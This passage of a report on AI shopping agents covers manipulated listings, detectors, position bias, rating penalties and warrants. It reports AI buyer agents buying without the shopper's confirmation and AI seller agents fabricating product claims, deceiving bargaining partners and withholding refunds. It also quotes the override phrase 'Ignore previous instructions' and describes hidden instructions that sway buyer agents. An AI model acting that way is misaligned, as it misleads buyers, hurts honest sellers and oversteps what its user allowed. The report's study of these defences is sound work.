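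Existing results on the evidence check are mixed. Qwen ranked products better with a manipulated page and the check (77.4) than with a truthful page and no check (66.5), so the check might also improve its rankings when no page is manipulated. With DeepSeek, the check kept many flawed products out of the top three but lowered the chance of a best product reaching it from 58% to 51%. A model that marks claims as unverified may also penalise good products with few documents, which would hurt small honest sellers most.

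If sellers manipulate one search in ten, as in the first section's example, and the agent buys its top pick, the check would prevent about 4.2 unsuitable purchases per 100 searches on Qwen. It would therefore be worth having if it caused fewer than 4.6 unsuitable purchases per 100 clean searches. On DeepSeek, that limit would be about 2.1.

### Screening out manipulative text

An agent can also try to recognise manipulative text and ignore it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027), in *GuardAgent*, a paper due to be presented in February 2027, describe a detector that writes its own rules:

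1. A language model drafts a few initial rules, for example about exaggerated claims or false urgency.
2. The detector sees an original product title and a manipulated version, and guesses which is manipulated.
3. After every three mistakes, it compares the titles it got wrong, looks for signs it missed and for harmless features that misled it, and revises the rules.
4. To judge a new title, it applies the latest rules and looks at the three most similar titles from its training.

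| Detector | Amazon: caught | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: caught | Yelp: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without rules or examples | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Initial rules, never revised | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| *GuardAgent* | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

A filter that looks for unnatural language caught only 1% to 2% of the manipulated titles. The reflective detector did worst when attackers swapped words for synonyms, especially in Yelp business names, which vary more than product titles.

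Many of the attacks were crude edits, such as misspelling words, inserting stray punctuation or changing "Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar" to "Full Waist Beginning Electric Guitar". The detector caught every example of a newer attack it had never seen, but the published example of that attack includes "Ignore previous instructions" and a string of exclamation marks. These results don't show whether the detector would notice a false claim about a dishwasher written in plain prose.

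False alarms matter more in a real shop than in this test, where half of the titles were manipulated. If only 10 of 1,000 Amazon titles were manipulated, the detector would catch about nine and flag 30 honest ones. It would also tend to flag the same honest sellers each time, since their titles stay the same, so a wrongly flagged seller could lose nearly all its sales through that agent. Yang and colleagues recommend human review before any decision with serious consequences.

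*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checks listings for persuasive arguments rather than odd wording. A language model scores each listing for appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. Listings that score too high go to the bottom of the ranking. The researchers designed the method for platforms, but it needs only the listing's text, so a buyer agent outside the platform could use it.

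They tested it on 1,152 texts that a program had tuned to raise an item's rank. One text moved a valve hose from tenth place to first by describing how the writer had tried and rejected named competitors. The method caught 90% of the texts that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those that imitated customer reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. With ten listings per search, about one search in nine would include a wrongly demoted honest listing if the errors were evenly spread.

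Yu and colleagues also measured how much simpler defences harm honest sellers. Paraphrasing or shortening every listing stopped about as many attacks as their own method, but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items out of the top three. Their method, which demotes only the sellers the judge flags, pushed out only 0.6%.

But the judge is designed to ignore whether a claim is true, because honest listings are full of specifications it cannot check. It also did much worse on web pages, where it caught only half of the imitation reasoning, than on Amazon listings. An agent could use it to remove sales talk and then check the remaining claims against evidence, though no experiment has combined the two steps.

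### Order effects and what it costs to remove them

Newer agents seem less sensitive to position than the 2025 models in the mock shop. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did. Agents and people both inspected lower-ranked listings less often, but rank affected the agents less. The agents tended to neglect the middle of the list most. Listing order affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason less. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one, so an operator can reduce the bias by paying for more computation. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that position affected most AI agents less than people when choosing songs.

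Order matters more when the options are nearly interchangeable. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models sets of five software tools that could all answer the same request. They measured the share of choices that would have to move for every position to be chosen equally often, which ranged from 17% for the largest Qwen3 model to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If all of DeepSeek's excess choices had gone to the tool listed first, the model would have picked that tool 70% of the time instead of 20%.

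Shuffling the product list once takes almost no computation, and it makes paying for a good position less worthwhile because a seller can no longer reliably profit from one. But the agent's choice for each shopper still depends partly on chance. In an experiment that balances the order, a model that always picks the first of two products picks each one half the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that this can look like indifference between the products. If the platform's order reflects its records of returns and complaints, shuffling also discards information unless the agent receives the original rank separately.

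To make each shopper's choice less arbitrary, the agent has to compare the products several times in different orders and combine the results. With eight bottles, it needs eight runs to put each bottle in each position once, while trying every order would take 40,320. Eight runs need eight times the computing, but the agent can do them in parallel to avoid a delay. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that averaging over different orders consistently reduces position bias in multiple-choice tests.

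Removing order bias doesn't always improve the decision. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared ten balanced orders with ten repeats of the same order when language models graded text. Balancing brought the grades detectably closer to human judgments in eight of twelve comparisons, mainly for models that had been strongly biased. An operator should therefore measure the bias first, since extra runs may be wasted on a model with little bias.

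Blankenstein and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a small model picks out the tools that can do the job and software then chooses one of them at random. The small model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of suitable ones, whose vendors would lose any chance of a sale. The method works when the tools are equally good, but for water bottles it would ignore differences in quality among those that met the request.

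Random choice would also change what sellers try to manipulate. Better wording would no longer help a bottle that already qualified, but a false claim could get an unsuitable one into the draw. If four bottles are dishwasher-safe and the agent believes a fifth seller's false claim that theirs is too, that seller wins a fifth of the sales. A seller could also get several chances by listing the same bottle under several names.

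The order of the documents can also make manipulation more effective. In Wen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek put the flawed product in its top three 76% of the time when the manipulated page came first and 58% when it came last. Shuffling the documents would keep sellers from relying on the first position, but most of the manipulation's effect remained even in the worst position.

### Reading fields instead of prose

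Descriptions seem to influence agents more than structured details do. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of tools' listings with random text and found that scrambling the description changed the models' choices more than scrambling the name or the list of inputs. An agent that read only fields such as price, weight and "dishwasher-safe: yes/no" would not see empty praise. A blank field is also easier to notice than a missing sentence.

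But the seller usually fills in the fields too, and can enter a false "yes" as easily as a false sentence. Fields make claims easier to compare and check, but they don't make them true. They also don't remove order effects, which Allouah and colleagues still found after replacing the shop's web page with plain product data. No experiment here compared the same agent reading prose and reading only fields while sellers manipulated both, so the benefit of fields is still a plausible guess.

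Fields do help an operator catch the agent's own mistakes. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) checked eight shopping agents' statements against the shop's records. Two agents made up product attributes in about a quarter of their descriptive claims, and the other six did so in about one in eighteen. The two worst agents got only about 3% of their numerical claims wrong.

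*Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a working system at the Indian retailer Flipkart that runs this kind of check. Before the shopper sees a recommendation, one AI agent compares the specifications it mentions with Flipkart's product data, while another looks up launch dates on the web. The comparison with product data catches specifications the recommending agent invented, but not false ones the seller entered in that data.

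### Finding sources the seller doesn't control

Giving the buyer agent more documents may reduce the influence of one manipulated page. DeepSeek put the flawed product in the top three 73% of the time with 22 documents, 77% with ten and 99% with five. The jump at five is probably exaggerated, because five documents contain little information about 20 products and one of the five is always the manipulated page.

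The agent also needs a way to identify independent sources. A seller's page disguised as an independent buyer's guide got the flawed product into the top three 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Telling an agent to prefer independent reviews could make that disguise more profitable. Software could check who owns a site or whether it earns commission. Those facts are harder to disguise than a page's tone, but none of these experiments gave them to agents.

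*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buyer agents pay small sums for independently verified facts. An agent looking for a used car under £9,000 might first spend a few pounds on specific questions, then put £20 towards an inspection of the best candidate. The proposal is untested. A £20 report would not be worth buying for a $25 bottle unless thousands of shoppers shared the cost. The agent would also still have to trust whoever sold it the fact.

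### One resistant model or several ordinary ones

The choice of model appears to matter a great deal. Bansal and colleagues tested six kinds of manipulation by embedding them in business descriptions in a simulated market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. Some weaker models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when its description contained hidden instructions, and they also paid more to businesses that used ordinary psychological tricks. Claude Opus had a perfect record in the fake-deal test described earlier.

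An operator can measure a buyer agent's resistance to persuasion in money. Buecheler and colleagues added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six such sentences each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from 40 cents to $5.35 on a $25 bottle. This increase shows how much a seller could gain by inventing the sentence. A large one doesn't prove that the model is irrational, because some of these sentences would be useful information if true.

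Taking a majority vote among several models makes the buyer agent harder to sway only if most of the models resist manipulation. Suppose three models make errors independently. If a manipulated page sways each model 20% of the time, it sways the majority about 10% of the time. If it sways each model 78% of the time, as it does Qwen without a defence, it sways the majority 88% of the time.

Different models voting on a purchase are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Blankenstein and colleagues found that five of their seven models, from five different companies, tended to favour the same tools. Voting should work better against a rewrite that sways only one model. It should also work better against order effects, since models differ in which positions they prefer. None of these studies tested a vote among buyer agents. An operator might do better to use the most resistant model and treat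 a second model's objection as a reason to investigate.

### Asking the shopper before buying

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone. The researchers asked 15 people to imagine themselves as particular shoppers and decide whether their agent should buy each offer, ask first or not buy, then put sixteen models in the same situations.

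The models bought too readily, even when the product suited the shopper badly or when they had reported that information the shopper needed was missing. When the only problem was a new seller with no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought without asking the shopper, but the models most prone to overstepping bought without asking at least 93% of the time. The instructions said that the shopper didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, which probably encouraged this, though real shoppers may well say the same.

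Some models recognise that evidence is missing and buy anyway, so the operator could add a fixed rule that a model must ask the customer before completing a purchase if it has marked an important claim as unverified. The payment system should enforce this rule, since a model may ignore an instruction to wait. In the tests on shop records, the open model GPT-OSS made 15.3% of its additions to the cart before the customer had confirmed.

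An agent that asked the user about every purchase would defeat much of the purpose of having one, and people who confirm constantly may stop reading what they approve. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of a person's decisions were enough to predict the rest with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. But what the system learned from someone's clothes shopping didn't carry over to hotel bookings.

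The question also has to mention any doubtful claim, for example "Only the seller says this bottle is dishwasher-safe." A shopper who is asked only "Buy this bottle for $25?" won't learn about the doubt. The agent could show its top three products with the unresolved doubts beside each, since manipulation often left a good product among them. This too is untested, and a busy shopper might simply approve whichever product came first.

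## Can a platform punish false claims it cannot check?

A platform can punish sellers for claims it can't check by lowering their ratings when they attract unusually many complaints. In simulations, a well-designed penalty protected buyers without reducing honest sellers' sales. But it works only if misled buyers complain much more often than satisfied ones, and the penalty alone did little to stop AI sellers from lying.

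Complaints are useful because buyers learn things after delivery that neither the agent nor the platform knew, such as whether a bottle survives the dishwasher. But many misled buyers stay silent. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed three US surveys and found that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in only about 45% of cases. Just 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer. Some buyers never discover the lie because they cannot check the claim, for example that a cotton shirt is organic. Other complaints are mistaken, as when a buyer blames the seller for a dent the courier made.

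### From complaints to a penalty

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, researchers simulate a market in which the platform sees only each seller's complaint rate, D:

D = p × H + q × (1 − H) + random variation

H is the share of buyers misled by the seller's false claims. It rises with the share of the seller's added claims that are false, and with the seller's reputation, because a trusted seller reaches more people. A misled buyer complains with probability p, and a satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability q.

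Reputation r runs from 0 to 1, which the platform displays as zero to five stars. Each round, the seller recovers some of the reputation it lacks and loses any penalty:

new r = r + ρ × (1 − r) − penalty

The simplest penalty is flat, a constant c times D. It hurts honest sellers because they get mistaken complaints in every round. If c is 1, ρ is 0.1 and 5% of satisfied buyers complain, an honest seller's reputation settles at r = 0.5, or two and a half stars out of five, where recovery equals the penalty.

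A flat penalty is also too lenient on trusted sellers. The paper assumes that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so fewer misled buyers complain. In its settings, misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. The trusted seller's average penalty for the same lie is therefore less than a quarter as large.

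Their alternative is CARP, short for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The threshold τ is 0.075 in the simulation, so the platform doesn't penalize a seller for a complaint rate of up to 7.5%. This protects honest sellers from the usual number of mistaken complaints. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for each complaint above the threshold is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with no reputation, which makes up for the misled buyers who don't complain.

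The platform can estimate τ from its own data. It treats a low complaint rate among its sellers as the rate of mistaken complaints and adds a margin, here half that rate. This works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. In the market that collapsed in Tang and colleagues' experiment, most sellers were lying, so the platform could have mistaken liars' complaint rates for the honest level. The platform can't estimate λ from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled. The researchers had to assume how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises.

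### Two sellers, one round

Suppose the maker of the sound water bottle and the maker of the warping one both have four stars (r = 0.8). False claims mislead 40% of the warping bottle's buyers, and a fifth of the misled buyers complain. As before, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and c is 1.

The sound bottle's complaint rate is 5%, below the threshold, so its maker pays no penalty. The warping bottle's rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 11%, which is 3.5 percentage points over the threshold. Its maker's penalty is (1 + 3.6 × 0.8) × 0.035 = 0.136.

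| | Complaint rate | Stars after a flat penalty | Stars after CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bottle | 5% | 3.85 | 4.10 |
| Warping bottle | 11% | 3.55 | 3.42 |

CARP more than doubles the gap between the two ratings, and the agents in ACES, the mock shop described earlier, responded strongly to a difference of just a tenth of a star. A rating penalty can therefore strongly deter false claims, but it also seriously harms honest sellers who are penalized by mistake.

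### Thirty merchants with real catalogues

The researchers tested CARP over five rounds on markets of 30 AI merchants, each selling for a different brand. They drew the products from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and almost 800,000 items. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote a listing. An added attribute counted as fabricated if the product's full record didn't support it. The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

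In a separate test, the researchers told merchants to list only attributes their product had. Under competitive pressure, the merchants still fabricated 63% to 80% of what they added. Of six wordings of the instruction, only a warning about complaints and penalties reduced fabrication substantially, and only with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, which still fabricated 48% and 43%.

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, restored their collapsed market with one sentence about honesty. The other instructions in the newer experiment's prompts may explain the difference. Some merchants were also told that beating competitors was their only objective. Others were told that they would lose the sale if they left out anything a top rival listed, and that they should ignore generic disclaimers, which comes close to telling them to disregard the honesty instruction. The newer result shows that a seller who puts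 sales above everything else can override an honesty instruction, but not that the instruction is useless to a seller who wants it followed.

The false claims also swayed AI buyers. Given a choice between an honest listing and a copy padded with invented features, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini picked the padded one at least 95% of the time.

The next table shows how much of their sales honest sellers kept under each policy.

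| Policy | Honest sellers' sales kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Average that favours recent complaints (EWMA) | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history (Beta reputation) | 96% |
| Alarm when excess complaints accumulate (CUSUM) | 96% |
| Flat penalty, c = 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the threshold | 89% |

Honest sellers keep 100% when there is no penalty because this measure counts only sales lost to mistaken complaints, not sales lost to rivals who lie. The combined harm to buyers and honest sellers was lowest under CARP with all four models.

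But the simulation gives all honest sellers the same rate of mistaken complaints. In a real store, wine glasses break in the post more often than spoons. With the settings in the water bottle example, an honest seller with a 10% complaint rate would fall to about two stars under CARP.

Honest small sellers are also more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, an honest seller with 1,000 orders a round will almost never exceed it. One with 40 orders exceeds it if four or more buyers complain, which would happen in about one round in seven. A platform could set a separate threshold for each category and combine several rounds of data for small sellers, though it would then respond more slowly to small sellers who lie.

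### Did the penalty make sellers honest?

CARP protects buyers even from a seller that keeps lying, because fewer people buy from it as its rating falls. To find out whether the penalty also made merchants more honest, the researchers compared three groups:

1. The first group faced no penalty and occasionally received a neutral note asking it to review how it had organised its listing.
2. The second group faced CARP and received the same neutral note.
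3. The third group faced CARP and received a different note, called SPARC, after its reputation fell. This note blamed the drop on something the merchant had changed and told it to reverse the change, without mentioning honesty.

The first two groups fabricated about equally often, so the penalty alone had almost no effect on what merchants wrote. In the third group, a version of the SPARC note that stayed in the prompt after the first drop in reputation cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points with the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points with the other two. When the note appeared only after each drop, merchants resumed lying once their reputation recovered. Explaining in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales was less effective and left fabrication near 50%.

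The researchers conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But SPARC sends merchants an explicit instruction to undo their last change, and no group received that instruction without a real penalty. The experiment therefore can't show whether the merchants learned from losing sales or followed the instruction.

A platform can add such a note only if it supplies the seller's agent. Sellers would have a reason to add it themselves only if the penalty made lying unprofitable. A platform could also send sellers a similar message when their ratings fall, although nobody has tested whether independent agents would act on it. This affects the results for buyers too, because every policy compared was tested with merchants that had SPARC.

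Newer models might learn from a falling rating without help, but they aren't reliably more honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over cheap groceries. Their honesty was scored from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). Agents that knew both sides' price limits when their opponent didn't averaged just over 1, the score for misleading but technically true statements. Training a small model to make more money made it a better but less honest bargainer.

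Claude models have not become steadily more honest with each release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that earlier Claude models had shown in a simulated vending business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later Claude model inventing a lower quote from a competing distributor to get a better price. Seller agents may also handle complaints unfairly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six simulated runs. A platform that relies on complaints should therefore collect them directly from buyers.

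### How much lying goes unpunished

A careful liar would keep its complaint rate exactly at the threshold, (1 + m) × q, where m is the margin the platform adds. If its claims reach every buyer, the share of false claims it can make without a penalty is:

f = m × q / (p − q)

The table uses a margin of one half.

| Example | Misled buyers who complain (p) | Satisfied buyers who complain (q) | Unpunished false claims (f) |
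|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown seller | 80% | 5% | 3% |
| Average fraud in Anderson's surveys | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Four-star seller in the earlier example | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Fraudulent computer repair | 6% | 5% | 100% |
| Unknown seller, many mistaken complaints | 80% | 20% | 17% |

The 30% and 6% are the shares of victims in Anderson's surveys who complained to the seller or manufacturer, and the other complaint rates are invented. In the computer repair example, a seller could make only false claims and still stay below the threshold, because its victims complain only slightly more often than satisfied customers.

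The formula also shows a gap in how CARP treats trusted sellers. CARP's extra severity towards them applies only when complaints exceed the threshold. Since fewer of a trusted seller's victims complain, such a seller can make more false claims than a newcomer before CARP penalises it at all.

AI merchants were bad at exploiting the threshold. When the researchers explained it and told merchants to stay just below it, the merchants fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims and lost their reputations. CARP kept harm to buyers between 24% and 35%, but two standard rules, EWMA and Beta reputation, did about as well. CARP's clearest advantage over them is that it spares honest sellers.

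### Sellers who plan to leave

Lowering a seller's rating deters false claims only if the seller cares about future sales. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied the histories of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative feedback, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Further negative feedback arrived 25% faster but had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received negative feedback more often than their lifetime average.

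The last finding could mean that sellers stop making an effort, or start cheating, once they have decided to leave. But bad feedback could also have driven out sellers who never planned to leave. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) noted that departing sellers might return under a new identity, which would let them escape a rating penalty.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent's choice between staying honest and cheating. A good reputation gives the agent a reason to stay honest because it brings future business, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money, which increases the gain from cheating them once. In an invented example, an honest seller earns $500 a month. By lying, it could make $1,400 this month, but it would then have to open a new account and earn $100 a month while rebuilding its reputation.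 If rebuilding takes one month, lying brings in $1,500 over two months instead of $1,000, but if it takes three, lying brings in $1,700 over four months instead of $2,000. A platform can therefore deter such sellers by making reputations slower to build, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

Ratings can still be informative when sellers keep their accounts and behave consistently. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fits a model to eBay data and estimates that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This helps a platform identify sellers who are always bad, but a seller can still behave well for 25 sales and then add a false claim.

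A platform may learn little even from ratings if accounts are easy to create and anyone can leave feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined an open registry in which AI agents are rated on blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that removing feedback from suspected fake identities left 16%, 78% or 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain.

A rating penalty also works only if buyers avoid sellers with bad reputations. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 sellers could charge for an expensive repair and do a cheap one that might not work. When the sellers' only goal was their own profit, four AI buyers earned a total of $160 over 16 rounds if they couldn't tell the sellers apart, but $55 if they could. They would have earned $102 by buying nothing. Buyers who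 could recognise sellers kept buying from those who had cheated them if the price was low enough. When sellers had no stated goal, however, recognising them raised the buyers' total from $103 to $184.

Those buyers knew only their own past dealings, whereas a platform can show everyone a rating. If it doesn't trust buyer agents to respond to the rating, it can rank penalised sellers lower. In Erlei and Meub's markets, a rule that forced sellers to fix the customer's problem worked more reliably than reputation, but a platform would need to know whether the problem had been fixed to enforce such a rule.

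### When agents or rivals file the complaints

Buyer agents could make complaints much more common. An agent could keep a copy of the listing, ask the shopper a month later whether the bottle had warped, and file the complaint itself. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites evidence that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT.

More complaints reduce unpunished lying only if they raise the ratio of p, the share of misled buyers who complain, to q, the share of satisfied buyers who complain. If agents raised p from 20% to 80% and left q at 5%, unpunished lying would fall from 17% of added claims to 3%. But if they also complained about every late parcel and raised q to 20%, it would stay at 17%.

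Buyers may also have their agents complain dishonestly to get refunds. The Chinese journalist 肖 (2026) reports in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* that some buyers send sellers AI-generated photos of damage and ask for a refund without returning the goods. A Hunan court convicted a man of fraud after he used fake pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to get more than 100 refunds, then resold the fruit. Sellers struggle to prove that a photo is fake, partly because platforms compress images and may remove the original data. One clothing seller saw signs that a photo was fake and refused a refund, but the platform paid the buyer anyway.

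A rival can profit from false complaints even without getting a refund. Suppose an honest seller has 1,000 orders and 50 mistaken complaints in a round. A rival would have to place 28 orders and complain about all of them to push the seller over CARP's threshold. If the seller has 40 orders and two mistaken complaints, the rival needs only two such orders. The attack does the most damage to sellers with high reputations, because CARP penalizes them more for each complaint above the threshold.

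Platforms can make such attacks harder by accepting complaints only from verified buyers and giving little weight to accounts that are new or complain unusually often. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted in the Chinese report, recommends human review of large orders and of refund requests from such accounts. Platforms could also ask a random sample of buyers about a specific claim, such as whether the bottle had survived the dishwasher. Complaints about late parcels would no longer count against the claim, and misled buyers who would otherwise stay silent might answer. A rival also couldn't choose which of its accounts the platform asked.

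## Does it help to check claims or to put money behind them?

Both can help, but only with claims that evidence can settle. In a simulated market where AI agents bought and sold goods, deceptive sales fell from 13% of all sales to 3% when sellers could offer a warrant, a stake they forfeit if a claim proves false. Checks can also remove most of the profit from cheating, provided they examine the product and not just the listing.

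### Why proof makes silence suspicious

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold information but can't falsify it. Suppose four makers have certified lab reports showing that their water bottles survive 50, 100, 150 and 200 dishwasher cycles. If nobody publishes, a buyer agent should expect each bottle to last 125 cycles, the average. The maker of the 200-cycle bottle therefore gains by publishing. The average of the other three is 100, so the maker of the 150-cycle bottle publishes too, and then the maker of the 100-cycle bottle. The agent can infer that the remaining maker has the worst bottle.

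Free text can't start this process, because the maker of the 50-cycle bottle can also write "200 cycles". Proof works only if it is cheap, the buyer's agent knows that makers have it, and the agent treats a maker's silence as a bad sign. Agents may not meet the last condition, since those that Wen and colleagues tested were worse at noticing that a drawback had been left out than at noticing a false claim. And if a report costs $2,000, a small maker of a good bottle may stay silent and be mistaken for the maker of the worst one.

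Verifiable claims from some sellers can also lead buyers to discount unsupported claims from others. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus studied eBay sellers who said, in the months after Hurricane Katrina, that their sales supported charity. Buyers value a link to charity but struggle to verify it. According to Chicago Booth, unsupported claims had little effect on buyers when other sellers made verifiable promises.

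Anyone can make a warranted claim without proving it first, but a liar expects to pay more for it than an honest seller does. Van Alstyne (2023) developed this idea in *Free Speech and the Fake News Problem*.

### How large the stake has to be

Of the two $25 water bottles in earlier sections, the sound one earns its seller $10 and the warping one earns $14 if buyers believe it is dishwasher-safe. Let the seller stake w dollars on each bottle, and let p be the chance that a misled buyer challenges the claim and wins:

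profit from lying = 14 − p × w

A seller who could make either bottle will choose the sound one if the expected forfeit, p × w, is more than $4, the extra profit from the lie. A seller who can't make a sound bottle, and whose only alternative is to sell nothing, will stop selling only if p × w is more than $14.

| Misled buyers who challenge and win | Stake that makes honesty pay better | Stake that makes lying lose money |
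|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 | $14 |
| 50% | $8 | $28 |
| 30% | $13.33 | $46.67 |
| 6% | $66.67 | $233.33 |

The 30% and 6% are the complaint rates from Anderson's fraud surveys. Buyers who can win the stake have more reason to act, so p may be higher for warrants.

Mistaken rulings raise the required stake. If honest sellers wrongly lose the stake on a share f of their sales, honesty pays better only when (p − f) × w is more than $4. If p is 30% and f is 2%, the stake has to exceed $14.29, and mistaken rulings cost an honest seller an average of about 29 cents a bottle. If p is 6% and f is still 2%, the stake has to exceed $100, and the average cost rises to $2 a bottle, a fifth of the profit.

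Sellers can't escape a warrant by opening a new account, as they can with the rating penalties in the previous section, because the platform already holds the money when the sale takes place. But warrants are usually voluntary, so a liar can decline to offer one. They deter lies only if buyers avoid products whose claims lack a warrant, or at least pay less for them.

### Ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers

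*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market built by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each round:

1. Each seller chose how many products to make, whether each was high or low quality, and which quality to advertise.
2. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, and chose what to buy.
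3. Buyers discovered the true quality and gave each purchase a thumbs up or down.

In half of the markets, sellers could also warrant a claim, and a misled buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. Challenges always produced the right verdict.

The platform fixed the prices. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, while passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. The stake on a high-quality claim was $8, so a liar who lost a challenge lost $2 overall. By the formula above, sellers earned more by being honest if buyers challenged more than a quarter of warranted lies.

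The table shows averages over five runs. Buyers' gain is what the products were worth to them minus what they paid.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants made both sides better off, mainly because sellers switched to high-quality products, which create more value. The researchers conclude that enforcement changed how sellers reasoned. With ratings alone, sellers' stated reasoning was mostly about repairing damaged reputations, whereas with warrants it was mostly about quality and truthful advertising.

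But the threat of losing money can't fully explain the result. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so a seller could lie without offering a warrant and still earn $6. The remaining deceptive sales each earned the seller exactly $6 and cost the buyer $4, which implies that no seller forfeited a stake, unless the accounts left forfeits out. GPT-4o may have become more honest because its instructions now described penalties for misleading claims. A seller agent that worked out the incentives would have kept lying without a warrant, and only choosier buyers could have stopped it.

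In the ratings-only market, only 13% of sales were deceptive, even though lying was always the most profitable choice for sellers.

### Where reputation fails

The researchers questioned sellers in every round of a ratings-only market to find out which weaknesses in the reputation system the sellers would exploit. The answers didn't enter the sellers' memories.

| Situation | Answers that chose to exploit it |
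|---|---|
| The market is about to close | 100% |
| The seller can swap a bad reputation for a new identity | 63% |
| Buyers don't yet know the seller | 43% |
| The seller can cut prices to build up a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16% |

These are answers to hypothetical questions, some of them leading. For example, the question about new identities included the premise that the sellers had many bad reviews because of past fraud. But the sellers' behaviour was consistent with their answers. About 26% of the products they listed in these markets were deceptive, and they took new identities about 11 times per run.

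Warrants should help most in the first three situations because the stake doesn't depend on future sales. In the markets with warrants, the number of genuine high-quality products didn't fall as the last round approached.

The researchers also tested financial pressure by posting one of three messages for sellers to read: that platform fees now took 50% to 65% of revenue, that rivals had cut prices by 18% to 25%, or that an $8,400 loan payment was due with $2,100 in the bank.

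| Message | Deceptive sales, ratings only | Deceptive sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces profit margins. But the platform still fixed all prices, so the price-war message didn't change anyone's margin. The results also varied widely between runs. Oddly, sellers under pressure deceived buyers far less often than sellers in the ratings-only market without pressure, who did so 46 times. Sellers could message each other in the pressure runs but not in the earlier ones, so the experiment can't show whether pressure makes sellers more or less honest.

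### Human buyers paid for the protection

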